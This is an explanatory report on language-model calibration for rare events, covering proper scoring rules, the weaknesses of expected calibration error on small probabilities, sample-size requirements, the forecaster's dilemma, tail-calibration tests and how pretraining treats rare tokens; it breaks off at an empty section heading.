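# How scale and post-training affect language models' calibration on rare events

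## Background: calibration, rare events and model scale

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time, the events it calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce probabilities for almost anything a user asks about, from next year's inflation to the course of an epidemic. Some of the outcomes people most want warning of are rare, and small probabilities are hard to get right and slow to check. This report asks whether models' probabilities for rare outcomes get closer to the real frequencies as the models grow larger and more capable, and how the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, affect those probabilities.

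How scale affects calibration on rare events depends largely on what counts as rare, what grows when a model "scales", and how the forecasts are scored. The scoring rule alone can reverse the result. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that, on the same forecasts, more capable models did better under one standard score and worse under another.

### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

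To check calibration, one groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts what happened. Suppose a forecaster has issued 1,400 of them:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

This forecaster is calibrated at 1% and at 50%, but its 10% forecasts are too low and its 90% forecasts are too high. Only the outcomes of all the forecasts in the 1% row can count against a 1% forecast of a flood, because a single flood is consistent with it.

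Calibration differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence in its answers and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and always claims certainty is more accurate but worse calibrated. Both examples concern uncertainty about the model's own answers, as does most research on language model calibration. Forecasting whether a dam will fail next year is different because the event itself is uncertain, so even a very well-informed forecaster would have to give a probability between 0 and 1.

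A forecaster can also be calibrated and still provide almost no useful information. Suppose 20 of 1,000 loans default. The base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in the relevant class of cases, is 2%. Ada gives every loan a 2% chance of default, so her calibration is perfect. The bank could use her number to set its reserves, but it already knew the base rate, and her forecasts don't help it decide which loans to refuse. Ben gives 100 of the loans an 11% chance of default and the other 900 a 1% chance. Of the first group 11 default, and of the second 9 do, so he is exactly as well calibrated as Ada. His forecasts are also sharper, meaning that they depart further from the base rate, and they correctly separate the riskier loans from the safer ones.

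*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows that the usual check of calibration can fail to distinguish an ideal forecaster from worse ones. The paper describes a simulation of 10,000 steps. At each step, the program drew a number to represent the state of the atmosphere, then drew the weather from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the number and issued the correct curve, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same wide long-run curve every time. The usual check is whether a tenth of the outcomes fall below each forecast's 10% point, a fifth below its 20% point, and so on. Both forecasters passed, as did two others with deliberate biases. The paper recommends choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

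Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make its calibration error as small as it likes, so a good calibration score doesn't prove expertise. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), randomised strategies can do this without any knowledge of the process behind the events. When events are rare, a model can look well calibrated simply by answering "about 1%" to every question about a rare event, provided the base rate for those questions is 1%.

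### The Brier and log scores

Scores that reward calibration and sharpness together avoid that trap. Write *p* for the stated probability of a yes-or-no event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better, as with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 and the log score is 0.36. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.7² = 0.49 and 1.20. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts.

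Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating what it believes. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying 90%. Absolute error lacks this property, since the same person would expect 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets as an exercise the general result that absolute error favours a forecast of 100% for any event that is more likely than not and 0% for any event that is less likely. A forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance would therefore do best by saying 0%.

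Foster and Hart explain that the Brier score splits into a calibration error and a "refinement" term, which measures how well the forecaster has sorted the cases into groups. Ada and Ben both have a calibration error of zero, and their Brier scores are 0.0196 and 0.0187. Ben's lower score comes entirely from better sorting. The difference looks tiny, which is a persistent problem with scores on rare events.

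Under a proper score, the true probabilities score best in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The reversal that Merrill and colleagues found is therefore not a contradiction.

### Three meanings of "rare"

In its simplest sense, a rare event is a yes-or-no outcome with a low base rate, usually below 5%, such as a loan default, a coup or a dam failure.

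People also use "rare" for the extreme values of a quantity, which make up its tail. A forecaster of measles cases might give a p90, a number that the count should stay below with 90% probability. Counts should exceed the p90 one time in ten, which isn't rare, but it is hard to know how high to set it. Merrill and colleagues asked models for five such values for each quantity, from p10 to p90. Picking a threshold, such as "more than 10,000 cases", turns a quantity into a yes-or-no event, but a forecast that is good at that threshold may be poor far above it.

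A third usage concerns knowledge that appears infrequently in training text. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey what happens to such knowledge in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Kandpal and colleagues that, within one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost exactly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size.

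That result does not carry over to rare events, because how often something appears in text can differ from how often it happens. Newspapers report most airliner crashes and almost no safe landings. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) mentions a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A larger model may have learned many more obscure facts about crashes and still estimate their frequency from how often newspapers report them.

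### Size, computation and capability

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, comes in versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training computation is the amount of arithmetic that training uses, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. "Scale" covers parameters, training text and training computation. "Capability" means how well the trained model does across many tasks.

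The measure of capability that matters most for this subject is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation between them:

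$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4, so a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. The units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without using a model's size, release date or computation.

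Ho and colleagues admit that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did so on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can inflate their models' rankings by training towards particular benchmarks. The models that Merrill and colleagues tested score from 114 to 155, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Applying any capability trend in their data to today's best models therefore requires extrapolation.

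Models can become more capable with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, and made up the difference with better post-training, the training that follows the initial pass through a large body of text. Ho and colleagues nonetheless put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5 by about a year's worth of progress at the frontier. We therefore cannot tell from a correlation between ECI and calibration whether size, data or post-training is responsible. To address this, Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models each before and after post-training.

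### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It minimises the log score of those predictions. Since the log score is proper, pretraining pushes the model towards the true frequencies, though these are the frequencies of words in text. The resulting base model will continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer a question.

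Instruction tuning continues training with the same kind of loss as pretraining, on a much smaller collection of requests paired with good responses. This teaches the model to answer requests, and it changes the model's target from text as people ordinarily write it to text that someone selected for being helpful.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then makes highly rated outputs more likely. Wagner and Abend stress that the reward is given to single responses, never to a distribution over them. With this reward alone, the model would score highest by putting all its probability on the best-rated response. In practice, developers also penalise the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

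Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests. Much of the recent progress in models that reason at length comes from RLVR. The reward is usually binary, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model was sure of it or guessed.

The assistants people use have usually been through several of these stages, so comparing a base model with its "instruct" version shows only their combined effect. Developers publish little that would help separate the effects of each stage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

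### Where to read a model's probability

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can ask it "Will the dam fail this year?" and read the probability of "Yes". That number may be incomplete, because answers such as "It will" and "Probably" can express the same belief. These probabilities are also not available for many commercial models.

One can instead run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. This works on any model, but an answer with a probability of 0.5% appears about once in 200 runs. The remaining method is to ask the model to state the probability.

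Wagner and Abend argue that, unless someone trains a separate probability estimator, the probability a model states is the only theoretically sound choice for events in the world. Their example is a biased coin. A model that imitates text will produce "heads" as often as writers do, while a model that tries to predict the toss correctly should name the likelier side every time, so neither frequency is the coin's bias. For an event with a 1% chance, the best one-word answer to "will it happen?" is always "no", so a model that answers perfectly would put almost no probability on "yes". The argument supports using stated probabilities but doesn't establish that these probabilities are accurate, and they shift with the wording of the prompt.

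The probability a language model states can differ greatly from how often it gives an answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to toss a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads. The model put a probability of 0.678 on "Heads", more than 130 times the correct value. Yet when they asked it to identify a distribution from its description, it was nearly always right for five of six common types. Larger models without special training sampled no better. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o may give 7 more than 60% of the time when a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10. These tests measure random drawing rather than forecasting, but they show that the frequency of a model's answers can't be used in place of the probability it would state.

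The token probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five models' answers to questions from four datasets and held each answer and its stated confidence fixed. They then measured the token probability of each answer after two different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of prompt determined whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Comparing a base model's token probabilities with an assistant's stated probabilities therefore changes the measurement as well as the model, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to post-training.

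## Measuring calibration when events are rare

Suppose the true chance that a dam fails this year is 1%. Cleo puts it at 5% and Dan at 0.01%, so her forecast is five times too high and his is a hundred times too low. Anyone living below the dam would probably rather rely on Cleo. On average, though, Dan gets the better Brier score and Cleo gets the better log score. Both scores are proper, so a forecast of 1% would get the best average score under either one. They differ only in how heavily they penalize each wrong forecast.

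### Absolute and relative errors

Suppose Cleo and Dan give the same forecasts for 1,000 such dams, and 10 fail. The table compares their total penalties with those of a forecaster who says 1%.

| Total penalty | Cleo (5%) | Dan (0.01%) | True chance (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 10 failures | 9.025 | 9.998 | 9.801 |
| Brier, 990 survivals | 2.475 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| **Brier, all** | 11.500 | 9.998 | 9.900 |
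| Log, 10 failures | 29.96 | 92.10 | 46.05 |
| Log, 990 survivals | 50.78 | 0.10 | 9.95 |
| **Log, all** | 80.74 | 92.20 | 56.00 |

The excess loss is the penalty a forecaster pays beyond that of someone who knows the true chance. Per dam, Cleo's excess Brier loss is 0.0016 and Dan's is about 0.0001. Her excess log loss is about 0.025 and his is 0.036, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a true chance *q* and a forecast *p*, the expected excesses are

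$$\text{Brier: } (p-q)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log: } q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Only the absolute gap between *p* and *q* matters for the Brier score. Cleo is four percentage points too high. Dan can't be more than one point too low, so his excess would stay at 0.0001 even if he said 0%. The log score depends on ratios. When a dam fails, Dan's penalty is ln 10,000, or 9.2, and Cleo's is ln 20, or 3.0. If Dan had said 0%, his penalty would be infinite.

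In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) state that, under the Brier score, a forecast of zero for any event less likely than not has a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true chance. They illustrate this with a chance of 0.1%, roughly what seismologists had calculated for a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson thinks this is reason enough to give up the Brier score. If an event has a chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, which Jewson considers a reasonably good attempt at a very small probability.

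Jewson admits that the case rests on intuition. Serafini and colleagues are less absolute, suggesting the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk and saying the Brier score may suit uses where it is less dangerous. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the log score for seasonal forecasts of drought in Britain because drought there is rare. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the log score makes sense for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. That seems right for most of the questions in this report, although which error does more harm depends on the decision the forecast is used for.

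The log score punishes underestimates heavily only when the forecast is close to zero, despite its reputation for punishing them in general. If Dan had said 0.2%, he would have been five times too low, while Cleo was five times too high, but his excess log loss would have been 0.008, a third of hers. To match her loss, he would have had to say about 0.03%, which is some thirty times too low. So a model that habitually assigns a probability of 5% to 1% events incurs a substantial penalty under the log score too.

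### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To look at calibration separately from sharpness, researchers usually draw a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of events against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Because forecasts can take any value, researchers first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot one point for each bin.

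Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With *N* forecasts in all and *n<sub>b</sub>* of them in bin *b*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean stated probability}_b\,\bigr|$$

In the table near the start of this report, the 10% row is off by 5 percentage points, the 90% row is off by 10, and the other two rows are exact. The ECE across all 1,400 forecasts is (200 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.10) / 1,400, or about 0.014.

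With ten equal-width bins, every forecast between 0 and 10% falls into the same bin. Suppose a model forecasts 0.2% on 500 questions and 3.8% on another 500, and the event happens 10 times in each group. The true rate is 2% in both groups, so the first forecast is a tenth of the true rate and the second is nearly double it. Yet the bin's mean forecast and observed frequency are both 2%, so its point lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

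Narrower bins would reveal that error, but it would still add little to the ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven flaws of the ECE, including its dependence on the scale of the probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 0.1% chance to events that happen 1% of the time has an ECE of 0.009, which is better than the 0.01 of a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to events that happen 51% of the time. *TCE* (2023) similarly argues that when probabilities are small, a low ECE may reflect either good calibration or just the small probabilities.

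Averaging over all questions dilutes the error further. If only a tenth of the questions concern rare events, that tenfold underestimate adds 0.0009 to the total. Evaluations of language models commonly report this kind of average. For example, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives Brier scores, ECE and reliability diagrams for models' forecasts of 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport. The overall ECE for such a set mostly reflects the sports questions, and it can be good even when forecasts below 5% are very poor.

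A simple alternative is to add up the stated probabilities of all forecasts below 5% and divide the total by the number of those events that happened. Lane's review includes this ratio of expected to observed events among its 82 measures. In the example above, the forecasts of 0.2% add up to 1 expected event where 10 happened, and the forecasts of 3.8% add up to 19 where 10 happened. Unlike the ECE, the ratio shows the direction of the error. But as with the ECE, pooling the two groups hides their errors, because together they have 20 expected events and 20 observed.

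An arbitrary choice of bins can also change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one season of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose determining the bins from the data. Their method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and assumes that the event frequency should never fall as the stated probability rises. Wherever it does fall, the method merges neighbouring groups until no reversals remain. It then draws a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's results would stray by chance.

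That band is essential for rare events. If no event followed any of the lowest forecasts, the merging procedure assigns them all a frequency of zero, whether they were 0.01% or 1%. The band shows whether there were enough forecasts for that zero to be informative.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a model has said "0.1%" on 300 unrelated questions and none of the events has happened. This record fits the forecasts, but a true rate of about 1% is still at the edge of what the data allow, because the chance of seeing no events at that rate would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. More generally, after *n* cases without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is close to 3/*n*, because (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 when *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact two-sided interval that Serafini and colleagues use is a little wider, with an upper limit of 1.2%.

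To separate a true rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, one can fix a cut-off in advance and conclude "1%" if at least that many events occur. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of each mistake:

| Forecasts | Conclude 1% if events reach | Wrong if the rate is 0.1% | Wrong if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 37% |
| 300 | 2 | 4% | 20% |
| 630 | 3 | 3% | 5% |

It takes roughly 300 forecasts to distinguish a 1% event rate from a 0.1% rate with moderate confidence, and about 630 to keep the chance of mistaking either rate for the other at or below 5%. This is a large, tenfold difference, and smaller ones take more forecasts to detect. Measuring a 1% rate to within about a fifth of its value takes about 100 events, and therefore about 10,000 forecasts.

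Smaller differences at lower rates are even harder to detect. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large, on 10,000 simulated map cells where the true probability was 0.1%. They declared a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. They could not declare a winner 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the log score. They recommend making this calculation before looking at any outcomes, to check whether the expected amount of data is enough to distinguish the forecasts.

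Cleo gets a better log score than Dan on average over many dams, but each failure carries so much weight that a short record can easily reverse her advantage. On 300 dams with a true failure rate of 1%, she gets the better score only if at least three fail, and there is a 42% chance that two or fewer will. A forecast of zero gets a perfect log score if the event doesn't occur in the sample, which Jewson overlooks in claiming that the log score favours a non-zero forecast over a forecast of zero in every sample.

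Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% on 100 questions will usually see some number of events other than one. Her expected ECE is 0.007, almost as large as the 0.009 that a tenfold underestimate of 0.1% would produce in unlimited data. Lane lists this flaw too. For a model of fixed quality, the measured ECE falls as the number of forecasts grows, so values from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

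All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that their bands need much the same assumption, and that it may not hold in practice. Three hundred questions about loan defaults in the same recession provide much less information than 300 questions about unrelated risks, because one shock affects many of the outcomes.

### Scoring a whole distribution

When the outcome is a quantity, such as next month's measles cases, a forecaster can give a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to this case. Let *F(z)* be the stated probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and let *y* be what happened. Then

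$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

where the bold 1 stands for 1 if *y* is at most *z* and for 0 otherwise. At each threshold *z*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most *z*?" Suppose a forecaster considers every number of cases from 0 to 100 equally likely, and there are 80. At the threshold of 40 the forecast was 40% and the answer was no, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. Adding up such scores over all thresholds gives a CRPS of 17.3. If there had been 50 cases, the CRPS would have been 8.3. The unit is cases, and for someone who names a single number with certainty the CRPS is just the distance by which it missed.

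A forecaster may instead give a few quantiles, such as the p90, which the outcome should stay below with 90% probability. The matching score for one quantile is the pinball loss. For a quantile at level *τ* (0.9 for the p90) with stated value *x*,

$$L_\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y\ge x\\ (1-\tau)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y<x\end{cases}$$

If the stated p90 is 1,000 cases, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 500 = 450 for an outcome of 1,500 and 0.1 × 400 = 40 for an outcome of 600. Each case above the p90 adds nine times as much loss as each case below it because outcomes should exceed the p90 one-ninth as often as they fall below it. Raising the stated value by one case lowers the loss by 0.9 when the outcome is above it and raises the loss by 0.1 when the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below the stated value, so here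 too forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

Neither penalty has an upper limit, and this matters a great deal for averages. Take a forecast with these five quantiles, and an outcome of 500:

| Quantile | Stated value | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| p10 | 200 | 30 |
| p25 | 350 | 37.5 |
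| p50 | 600 | 50 |
| p75 | 1,000 | 125 |
| p90 | 2,000 | 150 |

The mean loss is 78.5. If the p90 is changed to 1,000,000 and the other values stay the same, the p90 alone contributes a loss of 99,950, and the mean rises to about 20,000. If a model makes this mistake on one question in a hundred and scores 78.5 on each of the rest, its average rises from 78.5 to 278, and most of that average comes from the one mistaken p90.

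A yes-or-no question about whether cases will exceed 1,000 would not reveal the mistake. Both versions of the forecast have a p75 of 1,000, so both imply a 25% chance of exceeding it, and each gets a Brier score of 0.0625. Merrill and colleagues trace the reversal in their results to this kind of error in the p90, which affects the CRPS but not a Brier score at an ordinary threshold.

A single forecast can dominate the mean loss, which may make it a poor guide to a model's usual quality. Reporting the median loss as well would show whether a few questions account for the result. Still, a p90 of a million would certainly matter to someone who stocks vaccines according to it. The score also penalizes forecasts that are too low. If the p90 is 2,000 and a million people fall ill, the loss is 898,200, nine times the loss from the absurdly high forecast. A high p90 is therefore a mistake only if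 such outcomes are too rare to justify it, and checking this requires scoring the cases where little happened as well as the disasters.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the aftermath of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. A single earthquake doesn't refute a forecast of 0.1%, but if we score forecasts only when an earthquake happens, a forecaster who predicts a 100% chance of an earthquake every day gets a perfect score.

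Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, in a set-up similar to the weather simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. One forecaster again issued the correct curve for each case, and another issued the same long-run curve every time. A third, the "extremist", shifted the correct curve upwards by 2.5, about three times its standard deviation. The table gives each forecaster's mean CRPS on all outcomes and on only the highest 5%.

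| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct curve | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run curve | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist ranks last by far when the forecasters are scored on the full record, but first when they are scored only on the extreme outcomes. The log score produces the same reversal. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, because a good forecaster then rarely gives an extreme outcome a high probability.

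It also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models' forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Across all quarters, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time predicted growth best. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters did better. For inflation, selecting the extreme quarters made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, even though forecasting further ahead should be harder.

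*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a catastrophe loses nothing while none occurs, because nobody checks the forecast, and gets great credit when one does. If researchers test models only on booms that ended in a crash, they also reward a model that always predicts one.

Selecting cases by the forecast does not distort measured calibration in this way. Evaluators can examine every case to which a model gave less than 5%, or every case in which its p90 was above 10,000, because the model fixed those numbers before the outcome was known. They can also choose a class of questions in advance, such as all measles seasons, as long as they include the quiet seasons.

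### Scores and tests for the tail

A threshold-weighted score keeps all the cases and gives more weight to the part of the scale that matters. The weighted CRPS is

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

If *w(z)* is 1 above 10,000 cases and 0 below, the score adds up only the Brier scores for thresholds above 10,000. A season with 500 cases still counts, and a forecaster who gave high probabilities to enormous outbreaks that season gets a worse score. The weight has to apply to the thresholds *z*. If it applied to the outcome *y*, the dilemma would return, because the forecaster would do best by describing only what happens in the extreme cases. In the simulation above, with all the weight on the region of the highest 5%, the forecaster with the correct curve scores 0.018, the one with the long-run curve 0.019 and the extremist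 0.575. The extremist is last again, but the other two are now almost tied.

Weighting a score towards the tail can also mislead, because it doesn't make up for a lack of extreme outcomes. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed above it, and the forecaster who placed the least there scores best. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, meaning that very large values were relatively common. As they raised the threshold, significance tests with the weighted CRPS increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too light. In several of their experiments, the ordinary log score distinguished good from bad forecasts at least as well as the weighted scores did.

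*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 result by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail. Replacing only the farthest part of the true distribution can change the expected score by as little as one likes. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore warns that two forecasts with nearly equal scores may have very different tails.

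Allen and colleagues therefore test the tail directly. They choose a high threshold *t* and first compare how often outcomes exceed it with how often the forecasts said they would:

$$\text{occurrence ratio} = \frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\text{sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding } t}$$

If the stated probabilities add up to 20 and 35 outcomes exceed the threshold, the ratio is 1.75 and the forecasts were too low. For a yes-or-no event, the test consists entirely of comparing observed with expected events, as before.

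When forecasts are for a quantity, evaluators also check severity, meaning how far outcomes went beyond the threshold. Suppose a forecast gave a 4% chance of more than 10,000 cases and a 1% chance of more than 20,000, and there were exactly 20,000. Three-quarters of that 4% was for totals between 10,000 and 20,000, so this forecast gets a value of 0.75. Across many forecasts whose outcomes exceeded the threshold, a quarter of the values should fall below 0.25, half below 0.5, and so on if the forecasts are well calibrated. If most values are close to 1, the extremes were more severe than the forecasts allowed for.

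Forecasts can pass the severity check and fail the occurrence check, or the reverse. A forecaster who halves every probability above the threshold gets severity right but occurrence wrong. Allen and colleagues also construct a "misinformed" forecaster who gives the right probability of an extreme on average but assigns the high probabilities to the wrong cases. When an extreme occurs, that forecaster has usually predicted a mild one. They also prove that forecasts can pass the usual overall calibration check, which counts outcomes below each 10% point, without being calibrated in the tail. The test needs a threshold high enough to count as extreme but low enough for a fair number of outcomes to exceed it, so the sample sizes above still apply.

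For very small probabilities, one can also redesign the score itself. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score whose expected excess loss is

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite when a forecast is zero, and *α* sets the balance between the penalties for forecasting too high and too low. With *ε* close to zero, setting *α* to 0 gives half the Brier excess, and setting it to 1 gives nearly the log excess when probabilities are small. At 1.5, the score penalizes a forecast five times too high as much as one five times too low. At 2, it penalizes the low forecast about three times as much as the high one, the reverse of the log score. A user who fears missed disasters more than false alarms can therefore choose a proper score that reflects this.

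Parulekar and Liu designed the score for a different problem, estimating the probability that a small language model will produce a particular token when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They know the true probability in that setting, so they can measure the error against it. They also use the true probabilities as weights when averaging over events of very different rarity. Nobody knows the true probabilities of dam failures or epidemics. We can still compute the basic score from yes-or-no outcomes, but a higher *α* concentrates more of the total penalty on the few events that occur, so the ranking of two forecasters depends even more on whether two dams failed or three.

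## Pretraining: what model size does to small probabilities

Having few examples of rare events makes small probabilities hard to learn, just as it makes forecasts of those events hard to score. Pretraining adjusts a model's probabilities according to which words come next in the training text, and unlikely words seldom come next.

### Why log loss favours calibrated predictions

Suppose the word "collapsed" follows the phrase "the old dam has" in 1% of cases, and a model gives it a probability of 5%. The model computes a score for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Each time the phrase appears in the training text, training changes the score for "collapsed" in proportion to

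$$y - p$$

where *p* is the model's probability for the word and *y* is 1 if the word came next and 0 if it didn't. This follows from the slope of the log loss. In 99 cases out of 100 the push is downwards by 0.05, and in the remaining case it is upwards by 0.95. The average push is 0.04 downwards, which is exactly the gap between 5% and 1%. The pushes balance only when the model's probability equals the word's frequency.

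This works well when there are many examples. But suppose "collapsed" follows the phrase once in 1,000 times on average, and the phrase appears only 1,000 times in the training text. There is a 37% chance that the word never follows it there, in which case every update on the phrase lowers the word's probability. There is a 26% chance that it follows at least twice, which makes it look at least twice as common as it is. To estimate the probability accurately, the model has to learn from similar phrases, such as those about bridges and levees.

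Correcting a small probability also barely lowers the overall loss. If a word follows a certain phrase 1% of the time but a model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the error adds an average of 0.014 nats to the loss each time the phrase appears. If the phrase accounts for one in a million positions in the text, fixing the error would lower the average loss by about a hundred-millionth of a nat. Almost any improvement on common phrases would lower it more.

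Averaged over all tokens, pretrained models are close to calibrated. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, adjusted the predictions of 45 publicly available models after training to measure how much their log loss would fall with better calibration. The improvement was below 0.34% for every model. That average could still hide large errors on rare words.

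Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also point out that a predictor would be calibrated too if it always gave each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, as Ada did with the loans. Since so little of the loss comes from poor calibration, larger models must lower it mostly by using context better, as Ben did.

The same paper compares models of equal size that differ only in their random starting point or in details of their training. Their disagreement shrank slowly with size, by roughly a quarter to a third for each tenfold increase in parameters. In Pythia, a family of research models, it shrank even more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. Such tokens aren't necessarily rare, but the result suggests that chance in training still affects larger models' less certain predictions.

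### Answers to ordinary questions

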